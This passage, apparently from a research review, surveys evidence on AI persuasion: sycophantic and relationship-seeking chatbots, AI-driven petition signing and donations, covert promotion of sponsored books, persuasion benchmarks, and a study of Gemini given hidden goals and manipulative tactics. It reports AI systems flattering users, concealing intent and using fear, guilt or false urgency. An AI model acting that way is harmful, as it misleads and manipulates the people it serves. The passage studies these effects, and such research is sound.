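Sycophancy could also change whom people consult. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the first, 228 people were asked what they wanted from an adviser. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o. The sycophantic version gave them more emotional support and recognition than a neutral version did, but had no detectable advantage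 in information.

The longest study assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Every week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their AI and from close friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale for the sycophantic AI than for the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

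The effect on what people said they would do is small (d = 0.19). It appeared early and persisted but did not grow week by week. People who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend detectably less time with other people. The AI's memory was reset after each conversation, so a product that remembers its users might have a larger effect.

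Ibrahim and colleagues gave all versions of the AI the same instructions on tone and varied only how it responded to people's views. This separates the two better than a general instruction to be friendly, but not completely, because a second step removed validating language from the neutral version's replies and probably removed some warmth too.

In the analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift in advice-seeking, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. The three ratings overlap, so these shares add up to 141% and can't be read as separate contributions. Certainty about the answer did not account for the shift, and together these results suggest that people turned to the AI for other reasons.

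Perceived understanding followed different trends in the two long trials. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic AI over three weeks, while Kirk and colleagues found that perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week across all doses. The difference may be partly because half of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were discussing policy rather than their own problems.

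### Could devotion be the larger long-run risk?

A relationship with a chatbot could increase its influence over months by leading someone to consult it more often, even if each conversation is no more persuasive. As an invented example, suppose someone takes two of their ten decisions each month to a chatbot, and each conversation moves them 10 points towards what it recommends, for a total of 20 points a month. A more persuasive manner that adds 2 points per conversation would raise the total to 24. A relationship that leads the person to bring four decisions would raise it to 40. A test of a single conversation could therefore miss the main effect.

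A relationship with the AI could also remove a check on its influence. Friends and relatives can point out bad advice, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophantic AI may weaken the relationships that would otherwise limit its effects. In another of their studies, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI felt less need to discuss the problem further.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute treat relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities that can combine. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen gives the example of a system that uses rapport, or something it learned through the relationship, to persuade a user more effectively. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) makes a similar prediction about companion apps, because their users are emotionally attached to them and have told them a great deal. Neither source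 reports testing the combination.

A relationship might also matter more for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* finds that information drives changes in attitude but not in behaviour, and what does drive changes in behaviour is unknown.

However, short relational cues have added little wherever researchers have isolated them, including the warm tone that Yazan and colleagues tested and attentive listening by human canvassers. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user. Companion-like behaviour as a whole slightly lowered ratings among women and had no significant effect among men.

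The null results are weaker evidence about devotion than about warmth, because ten minutes of good listening can make a stranger seem pleasant but would rarely make them seem devoted. Hackenburg and colleagues also matched their persuaders with strangers, so the contest with expert humans doesn't measure what an established relationship would add.

A stronger objection is that an AI people value for taking their side may lose its influence when it argues against them. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. On this view, a devoted AI would have the most influence where the user has no opinion yet, such as which pension to choose or whether a news story is reliable, and the least on firmly held political beliefs. The eight-week covert trial would then have been a poor test of this influence, because its chatbot argued against people's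 existing views.

Current evidence suggests that weeks of using relationship-seeking or sycophantic AI make people feel more understood and slightly more inclined to rely on it. It is not known whether they then believe its arguments more.

### A trial that would separate the relationship from the argument

A decisive trial would build the relationship first and test persuasion afterwards. Participants would spend four weeks talking about everyday matters with an AI steered to a dose of either 0.5 or −0.5. In the final session, everyone would read the same arguments, in the same plain tone, for a policy they had no firm view on. Half would get them from the AI they knew and half from one introduced as new.

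The new AI is necessary because a month of pleasant conversations might raise trust in chatbots generally. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's views of their own AI companion strongly predicted their views of an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. This correlation may only reflect that people who like one chatbot tend to like others, but the trial still has to allow for the possibility that trust carries over. If the relationship itself persuades, the relationship-seeking dose should increase the shift in opinion with the familiar AI, and increase it less or not at all with the new one.

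Suppose the relationship adds 4 points with the familiar AI and nothing with the new one. If opinion changes vary as much as in the flood-barrier trial, researchers would need about 1,130 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction. To allow for a tenth dropping out, they would have to recruit about 5,000 people, roughly two and a half times as many as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

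The same trial could randomize whether the AI agreed with people during the four weeks, to separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of taking their side. A second set of arguments, against something the person already believed, would test whether disagreement cancels the benefit of the relationship.

To test whom people consult, the researchers could give participants an unfamiliar choice, such as between two savings accounts, and let them ask their AI, read an independent guide or call a friend. The researchers would record which source participants used first and whether participants followed the AI when it recommended the worse account, and would explain the error afterwards. If people asked the relationship-seeking AI more often but were no more convinced by the same arguments when it made them, its influence would come from the number of conversations, and a benchmark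 that scores one conversation at a time would miss it.

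## Opinions and actions as outcomes

Most of the persuasive effects described so far are shifts on a rating scale. People can move from 50 to 60 on a slider about the speed limit without giving anything up. Signing a petition for the limit is a yes-or-no choice that requires a name and an email address, and donating to the campaign requires money. In the flood-barrier trial, the assistant's tone seemed to affect confidence ratings but not budget decisions.

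Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) show in *Whale You Go Green?* how much the choice of outcome can matter. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainability with a text chatbot, to discuss it with one of four avatars that had a face and a voice, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, and likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson. All five AIs had the same block of facts about packaging.

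| Difference from no conversation | Typed chatbot | Ordinary woman | Beluga whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-packaging products chosen, out of 4 | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| Environmental attitudes (1 to 7) | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.36 |

All four avatars affected which products people chose and the typed chatbot did not, which suggests that a face and a voice make the difference. But only the whale avatar had a reliable effect on attitudes, and none of the AIs detectably changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause. The product choices were also between pictures with matched prices, and nobody bought anything. The AIs shared their figures mainly on request, so people may not have heard the same facts even though the AIs had access to the same ones.

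### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the largest test of AI persuasion on actions, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. In each of its two experiments, software assigned people to one of eight real petitions, such as one for a voting system in which seats match votes. An AI then spent about seven minutes trying to get the treatment group to sign, while the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition page, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign.

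The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Its effects on other actions in the first experiment were smaller. People donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus to the organization behind the petition, and they made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money for it. The increase in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

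The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each. Two relied on facts, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action achieves. Five others each used one technique: stirring emotion, having people plan when and how they would act, describing them as people who act on their values, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, or asking them to imagine regretting that they did nothing. The eighth let the model combine all of these.

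Every strategy raised petition signing. The combined one raised it most (23.7 points), followed by planning (21.2) and commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue raised it least (16.2), although they changed opinions most. Similarly, in the first experiment, an instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions, but signing rose by about 12 points with the facts and 13 without them.

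Facts do seem to move people to act, since 16.2 points is about four-fifths of the average for the other strategies. With groups of this size, the 95% interval for the shortfall from that average runs from roughly 1 to 7 points.

Some of those 16.2 points may come from the request to sign rather than from the facts. Every persuader had instructions to get a signature, while nobody in the control group heard about the petition during the chat. If a bare request accounted for 12 points, facts about the issue would add only about 4 and the combined strategy almost 12. The relative difference between the strategies would then be much larger than it is in the totals. No group received a request without arguments, so the experiments can't measure the effect of the request alone.

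### Why opinions and signatures can diverge

The researchers also compared each condition's effect on opinions with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They conclude that findings about opinions may generalize poorly to behaviour.

These correlations are weak evidence of a separation because they are based on few conditions. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relationship remains possible. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

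People's ratings of how much they learned give a clearer result. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). The same approximation gives intervals of 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, which don't overlap. Information, at least about the issue, therefore seems to matter less for signing than for opinions.

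One reason may be that the two outcomes depend on different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are sceptics at 3 on a 7-point scale and half are supporters at 6. One chatbot moves every sceptic to 4, which raises average support by half a point, but wins no signatures. Another persuades 10 supporters to sign, which raises signing by 10 percentage points, but changes no opinions. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had been too close to the top of the scale to rise, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

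A trial in China found a similar gap with a much costlier action. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 participating parents, to a chatbot or usual care. The chatbot answered parents' questions about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Most families in China pay for this vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose.

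After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group. But the chatbot had no detectable effect on confidence in the vaccine or on the share of parents who said they were willing to have their daughter vaccinated (70.9% against 68.1% at the end). More than 70% had been willing from the start, so many parents, like the petition's supporters, already agreed but had not yet acted.

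This is good evidence that an informative chatbot can move people to act. Parents asked most often about safety, but they also asked about prices, appointments and where to get the vaccine. Knowing how to book helps parents who have already decided to vaccinate. Some of the effect may also have come from the reminder, because the comparison group had no chatbot. Of the 92 successes, 75 were appointments rather than completed vaccinations.

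Older research on persuasive messages gives further reason not to assume that effects on opinions and actions generally differ. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in messages. The relative effectiveness of different versions was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Those studies predate today's chatbots, and an average allows for exceptions, but they are better evidence of how opinions and actions usually relate than 23 conditions tested on ten petitions.

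### Giving money away

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children in the fundraising experiment from the contest with expert humans. Persuadees talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, typically for ten minutes, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), or about 7 pence. With the AI, the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

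The AI's only strategy was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and it wrote at its usual speed and length. The experiment had no version in which the AI left out the facts, and none in which it wrote at human speed, so it can't show whether the AI raised more money because of its content or its delivery.

People also rated the AI higher on all seven ways of encouraging a donation, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a good general impression of the AI may have raised all seven ratings. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was for helping people plan how to act, while its lead for explaining the impact of a donation, the strategy it actually used, was only 10.3 points. Such ratings can reflect real differences, since people in the petition experiment generally rated each strategy highest on the mechanism it was designed to use.

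By the follow-up four and a half months later, the AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk to 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. But this kind of fading matters less for a completed action than for an opinion. The charity keeps the first donation, and a signature stays on the petition even if the signer later loses interest.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested fundraising without a conversation. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each person read six unlabelled posts of up to 280 characters, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5, and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. In the first experiment, the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, they received 13.3% and 10.5%. The AI's leads were small, as one would expect if AI persuades mainly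 by saying more, because the character limit removed that advantage. But this task differs too much from giving to one charity after a chat to compare the results directly.

Ratings were also a poor guide to donations in the second experiment. Posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Yet readers did not rate the tailored posts as significantly more persuasive, and for the AI's posts the two average ratings were almost identical (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). Readers gave clearly lower ratings to AI posts tailored to the wrong kind of person (4.55), but mistargeted posts overall raised about as much as generic ones. A charity relying on the ratings would have worried about mistargeting and seen no point in tailoring. However, the benefit of tailoring is uncertain because it did not appear in the first experiment's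 donations.

### Choosing a product

Unlike a donor, a buyer gets something in return and often has no strong preference among the options. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, so any preference for them had to come from how the system presented them.

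| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chat, AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| The same, without labels, AI told to hide its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the AI was promoting, and their detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly promoting AI noticed bias, but they usually named the right books. When the AI hid its intent, its promotion was harder to detect, but it was also 20 points less persuasive.

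Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference. Telling the AI in the chat to promote sponsored books added 34 points, with the same screen and catalogue. That instruction changed both content and delivery. The AI wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books, praised them and tied them to the reader's tastes. It added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. It seldom made outright false claims.

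Readers chose a sponsored book more often when the AI gave more caveats and flatter descriptions of the unsponsored books. Salvi and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since the AI chose its tactics in response to each reader. If the tactics did cause the choices, the AI persuaded readers largely by withholding reasons to want the unsponsored books. Fact-checking would miss this because a flat description can be accurate.

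Labels and a warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, runs from about 12 points lower to 1 point higher, so labels may help moderately. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate studies about two weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

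After choosing, people could exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences among the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI had created genuine conviction, but it could also mean that most people didn't care much. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and people that indifferent are easy to steer from one book to another. The result shows that AI can redirect a choice when little is at stake, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could sell people something expensive or change a vote.

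### Which findings about content carry over

Conversations with AI can change people's opinions and also persuade them to sign petitions, make small donations and book a vaccine. AI can persuade people to act while relying on facts, since the weakest petition strategy, the fundraising AI and the vaccine chatbot were all informative.

The strategies rank differently for petition signing than for opinion change, with facts about the issue coming last. People also signed no more often in the conditions where they reported learning more, so there is no evidence that more facts produce more action. False claims seem to shift opinions about as well as true ones, but none of these experiments compared the two for signatures or donations.

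Facts about the action, such as what a donation buys or how to book an appointment, may prompt more action than facts about the issue. The fundraising and vaccine results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of such facts, and in the petition experiment, facts about impact worked less well than planning or commitments. It is also unknown whether a chatbot needs facts at all to get people to act. When Costello and colleagues removed facts from a debunking chatbot, it lost most of its effect on belief. Testing this with a petition would require one group that receives only a friendly request to sign and another that receives the same request with the facts.

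## What persuasion benchmarks measure

Trials with people are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, and researchers can't ethically test some kinds of persuasion, such as terrorist recruitment, on anyone. Many evaluations therefore replace the person with software. One language model acts as the persuader, and a second usually plays the persuadee. The score may come from a fixed rule (such as whether the persuadee made a payment), a third model that judges the conversation, or the persuadee's stated beliefs before and after.

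### Three automated tests

OpenAI created two of these tests, MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, for its safety evaluations. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran adapted versions of both, along with seven tests from academic papers, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the persuadee in tests that needed one.

In MakeMeSay, the persuader receives a secret codeword, such as "bridge", and has 15 rounds of conversation to get the persuadee to say it first. Afterwards the persuadee tries to guess the codeword, and the persuader wins only if the guess is wrong. A high win rate shows that a model can steer a conversation without revealing why. It is weak evidence that the model can change minds, because the persuadee can say "bridge" without changing a belief or giving anything up.

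In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from another model, which holds an imaginary $100. The conversation ends when the second model donates or withdraws, or after ten turns. The score is the average donation over 250 conversations, so it shows how much money the persuader obtained but not how it did so. A persuader that invents a medical emergency would score the same as one that flatters the other model if both averaged $40.

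A third test, Subjective Opinion, uses ordinary argument. The persuader supports one of 100 claims about social or political issues, sending four messages and receiving three replies. The persuadee rates its support from 1 to 5 before and after, and

score = change in rating / largest possible change in that direction.

Moving from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, while moving from 4 to 5 scores the full 1. A high average shows that the model can lead GPT-4.1-mini to report more agreement. This test is the most similar of the three to the opinion trials with people, but the score doesn't depend on whether the arguments are true or well reasoned.

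### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

If all these tests measured one ability, they should rank models in a similar order. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues reported how nine of them ranked the same fifteen models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

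ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Over the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation was only 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. For fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's position typically differs by about 5.3 places (root mean square) between two tests, compared with about 6.1 if the models were ranked at random.

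Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most tests. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten locally run models and 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.19) among the five frontier models.

Some of this drop is expected because models of similar ability are harder to rank. A different five might also have produced more agreement. But safety rules mainly concern the most capable models, and for these five, the choice of test largely determined which one looked most persuasive.

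Noise in the individual tests explains little of the disagreement. The eight tests' reliability, measured by comparing scores on two halves of each test's items, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

### Refusals can look like weak persuasion

Every test instructs the model to persuade, but some models decline. Dementaviciute and colleagues normally scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. When they left refusals out, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1's refusal of every MakeMeSay game accounted for more than half of the increase.

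Models can also decline less openly. In the False Claim test, each model is asked to write 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence, one for each combination of 120 questions and 11 persuasion strategies. GPT-4.1-mini reads each paragraph and answers the question, and the score is the share of answers that repeat the falsehood. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. In the paragraphs where it argued as instructed, it scored 91%, compared with a median of 63% for all the models.

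The standard score mixes the two. If corrections never mislead the persuadee, then roughly

standard score = share of paragraphs that argue as instructed × success rate of those paragraphs.

Multiplying how often a model complies by its success rate when it does gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 33% (0.36 × 91%). The most compliant model in the comparison declined only 12% of the time. A model with that compliance rate and the median success rate would score about 55% (0.88 × 63%), ranking above GPT-5.6 Sol despite being less persuasive when it complies. Across the fifteen models, those that declined more often tended to score lower (ρ = −0.81).

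The 91% could still overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model argued for only some of the claims it was assigned. If it corrected the absurd claims and supported the plausible ones, the claims it argued for were easier to defend than those of a model that supported nearly all of them. A fairer comparison would use only the combinations of question and strategy for which both models argued as instructed.

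Both ways of scoring are valid. The standard score indicates what a released model is likely to do for someone who asks it to mislead people, while the score without refusals is closer to what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. Developers can measure that capability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training.

### General capability

The other reason the tests disagree is that some reward general ability more than others. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave every model a capability score based on two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. Rankings on Subjective Opinion closely matched the capability ranking (ρ = 0.90), and rankings on MakeMeSay correlated with it moderately (0.58). MakeMePay rankings had almost no correlation with capability (−0.04), and False Claim rankings had a negative one (−0.57) because more capable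 models declined that task more often.

Two tests can therefore agree simply because both favour capable models. A partial correlation removes this shared influence. If ρ(A, B) is the correlation between tests A and B, and C is capability, it equals

[ρ(A, B) − ρ(A, C) × ρ(B, C)] / √[(1 − ρ(A, C)²) × (1 − ρ(B, C)²)].

Subjective Opinion correlates at 0.56 with Reduce Meat, in which the persuader tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. Subjective Opinion correlates with capability at 0.90, and Reduce Meat does at 0.63. When we control for capability, the numerator of the partial correlation between the two tests is 0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63, which is almost zero, so capability accounts for nearly all of their correlation. Across all eight tests, removing the effect of capability lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15.

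A persuasion test can still be valid if its scores rise with model capability. If information persuades people, a model that knows more should persuade better. But a weak model may also score badly because it goes off topic or ignores its instructions. Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Dementaviciute and colleagues cite, found that larger models' persuasive advantage mostly disappeared after adjusting for such failures.

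Refusal and capability together may explain why the tests seem to fall into two groups. Results from the five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while results from the three reliable tests of manipulation agreed neither with one another (0.03) nor with the rest (0.06). Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the effect of either capability or refusals. They tried eighteen groupings, including this one, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of attempts.

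### What the tests hold constant

Judging by their descriptions, the methods do little to separate argument content from relational delivery. In the table below, a feature is "fixed" if the test sets it in advance for every model, "varied" if the test compares different versions of it, and "ignored" if the test leaves it up to the model and the score doesn't isolate its effect.

| Test and task | Argument content | Warmth | Confidence | Persistence | Perceived devotion |
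|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat: encourage eating less meat | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 5 rounds | Ignored |
| Mislead Debate: defend a wrong answer against two other models | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 2 rounds | Ignored |
| Subjective Opinion: argue for a social or political claim | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 4 messages | Ignored |
| Rationale: justify choosing one of two arguments | Partly fixed | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 1 message | No persuadee |
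| False Claim: support a false answer | Varied, 11 strategies | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 1 message | Ignored |
| Benign Request: overcome resistance to a harmless request | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Capped, 10 turns | Ignored |
| MakeMePay: obtain money | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Capped, 10 turns | Ignored |
| MakeMeSay: elicit a codeword | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 15 rounds | Ignored |
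| Rewrite Text: make a human text more persuasive | Partly fixed | Ignored | Ignored | Fixed, 1 message | No persuadee |

All nine tests give the model a goal, but none controls which arguments it uses. Rewrite Text comes closest because every model starts from the same 230 texts, but a model can still add statistics or compliments. False Claim uses eleven strategies, including appeals to authority and conformity, but a strategy can change both content and tone, and the standard score combines the results for all eleven.

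Benign Request is the only one of these benchmarks that clearly lets the persuader ask again after a refusal, since the conversation continues until the persuadee has refused four times. But no version of the test stops after the first refusal, so it can't measure what the extra pressure adds. The score is a judge model's rating of how effective the persuader was, and the persuadee's decision doesn't count.

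A judge's impression may depend little on the quality of the argument. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares 13 people with nine language model versions in 192 political debates. Crowd workers found all nine models more persuasive than any of the people, but the models ranked much lower when formal debate rules determined the logical winner.

Test designers could separate some of these factors with little extra work. A second model could rewrite each of the persuader's messages in a flat tone before the persuadee reads it, and the drop in score would estimate how much the original tone had added. The estimate would apply to people only if the simulated persuadee reacted to tone as people do.

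### How well a simulated persuadee stands in for a person

Current models seem to react to tone differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses an online forum whose members mark the replies that changed their view. The strongest cues were largely the same for models and people, but models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. New information and assertive language swayed people more than they swayed models. A test that uses a current model as the persuadee would probably underrate a chatbot that persuades through emotional appeals, and perhaps one that persuades through confident wording.

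People also differ in how far they react to evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe this with a standard formula, which for a yes-or-no question becomes

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

Someone who follows the rules of probability exactly has α = β = 1. Testimony that is four times as likely if a defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent would move them from even odds of guilt to 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who underreacts to the testimony, with β = 0.5, would reach only 2 to 1, or 67%. When Cheng and colleagues had models judge historical criminal trials, the large models came fairly close to the rules of probability by default, while people often depart from them. Simulated persuadees may therefore be easier to move with evidence than many people are,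 and may differ less from one another.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that none of the models tested could reproduce participants' starting opinions. Some simulated changes in belief acceptably, but only when the researchers supplied realistic starting opinions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a simulated persuadee with an explicit record of its beliefs, updated after every message, scored 81 for human likeness, compared with 64 for ordinary prompted persuadees and 80 for a human reference.

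A simulation that gets the average right may still be wrong about individuals. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of the same people. The average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 and 4.77 on a 9-point scale, but the scores for individual conversations correlated at only 0.45, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.65. A judge model produced both sets of scores, so the study didn't compare the simulation with actual changes in people's opinions.

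None of these studies tests attachment, and a simulated persuadee can reveal very little about it. A simulation can show whether a persuader offers friendship or claims to care, and how another model responds, but not whether a person would miss the AI after a month or start asking it for advice instead of asking a friend. Telling the persuadee to act lonely would only produce a model's guess at how lonely people behave. To be credible, a simulation would first have to reproduce known human results, such as Kirk and colleagues' finding that the strongest dose of relationship-seeking created less attachment than a moderate one.

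### Testing manipulation on people

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on real participants. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered three domains:

- In public policy, people considered a national proposal and could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus.
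- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to invest a real bonus in the same way.
- In health, they chose between two fictitious food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

The donation, investment and trial were fictitious too, but participants learned this only afterwards.

A third of the participants read flip cards that favoured one option. Another third chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. The rest chatted with a version that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

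Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often the model manipulates, separately from efficacy. A judge model checked each reply for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises and turning people against another group. In the policy conversations, the only ones they analysed this way, 8.8% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had only a goal, and 30.3% did when it was instructed to manipulate. The rates were much higher with simulated participants, at 22.3% and 64.5%, so simulations may also misrepresent how a persuader behaves.

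Efficacy is the odds that people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to a model, divided by the same odds for people who read the flip cards. In finance, for example, 314 people changed sides after talking to the model that had only a goal and 190 did not, so the odds were 1.65. With flip cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.65 / 0.54, or about 3. The table gives the underlying percentages. Its first three rows include only people who started on the other side.

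| Outcome | Flip cards (%) | AI with a goal (%) | AI told to manipulate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Changed sides, finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Changed sides, health | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Committed money, policy | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Committed money, finance | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Committed money, health | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI had its largest effects on beliefs in finance and its smallest in health. Finance was also the only domain in which it clearly increased the share of people who committed money. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind, concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

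The comparison with flip cards explains part of the pattern. In health, the cards contained supposed reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other domains. Participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health. Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two, so an average over all three may not describe any one of them.

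### Why more manipulation did not reliably persuade more people

In public policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but the share of people who changed sides rose by only about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a decrease of roughly 3 points to an increase of 10, so a moderate increase remains possible. In finance and health, the same instructions significantly increased some changes in belief. But there are no cue counts for those conversations, and only the goal-driven version had instructions not to deceive, so the extra persuasion could have come from false claims.

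Results for individual cues were also mixed. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it turned them against a group or made them doubt their sources of information. No cue was significantly related to what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

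Errors in counting the cues would also hide a relationship. The judge model was right about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set.

Another, simpler explanation is that a model using few manipulative cues can still persuade with ordinary arguments, and efficacy includes their effect. In public policy, the version given only a goal was almost as effective as the manipulative one, which suggests that most of its effect there didn't depend on the eight cues. This fits evidence from other trials that information accounts for much of the persuasive effect.

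The eight cues don't include warmth, confident wording or claims to care about the user. The trials' closest measure of perceived devotion is a survey item on whether the chatbot's "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself". On a scale from 1 to 5, users of the version with only a goal gave it an average of 3.8 in finance, 3.6 in public policy and 2.7 in health. Many of them evidently thought that a chatbot with a hidden goal was trying to help them. The chatbot was also least persuasive in health, but with only three domains, which differed in many other ways, this is at most weak evidence of a link between perceived devotion and persuasion.

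### Willingness to persuade

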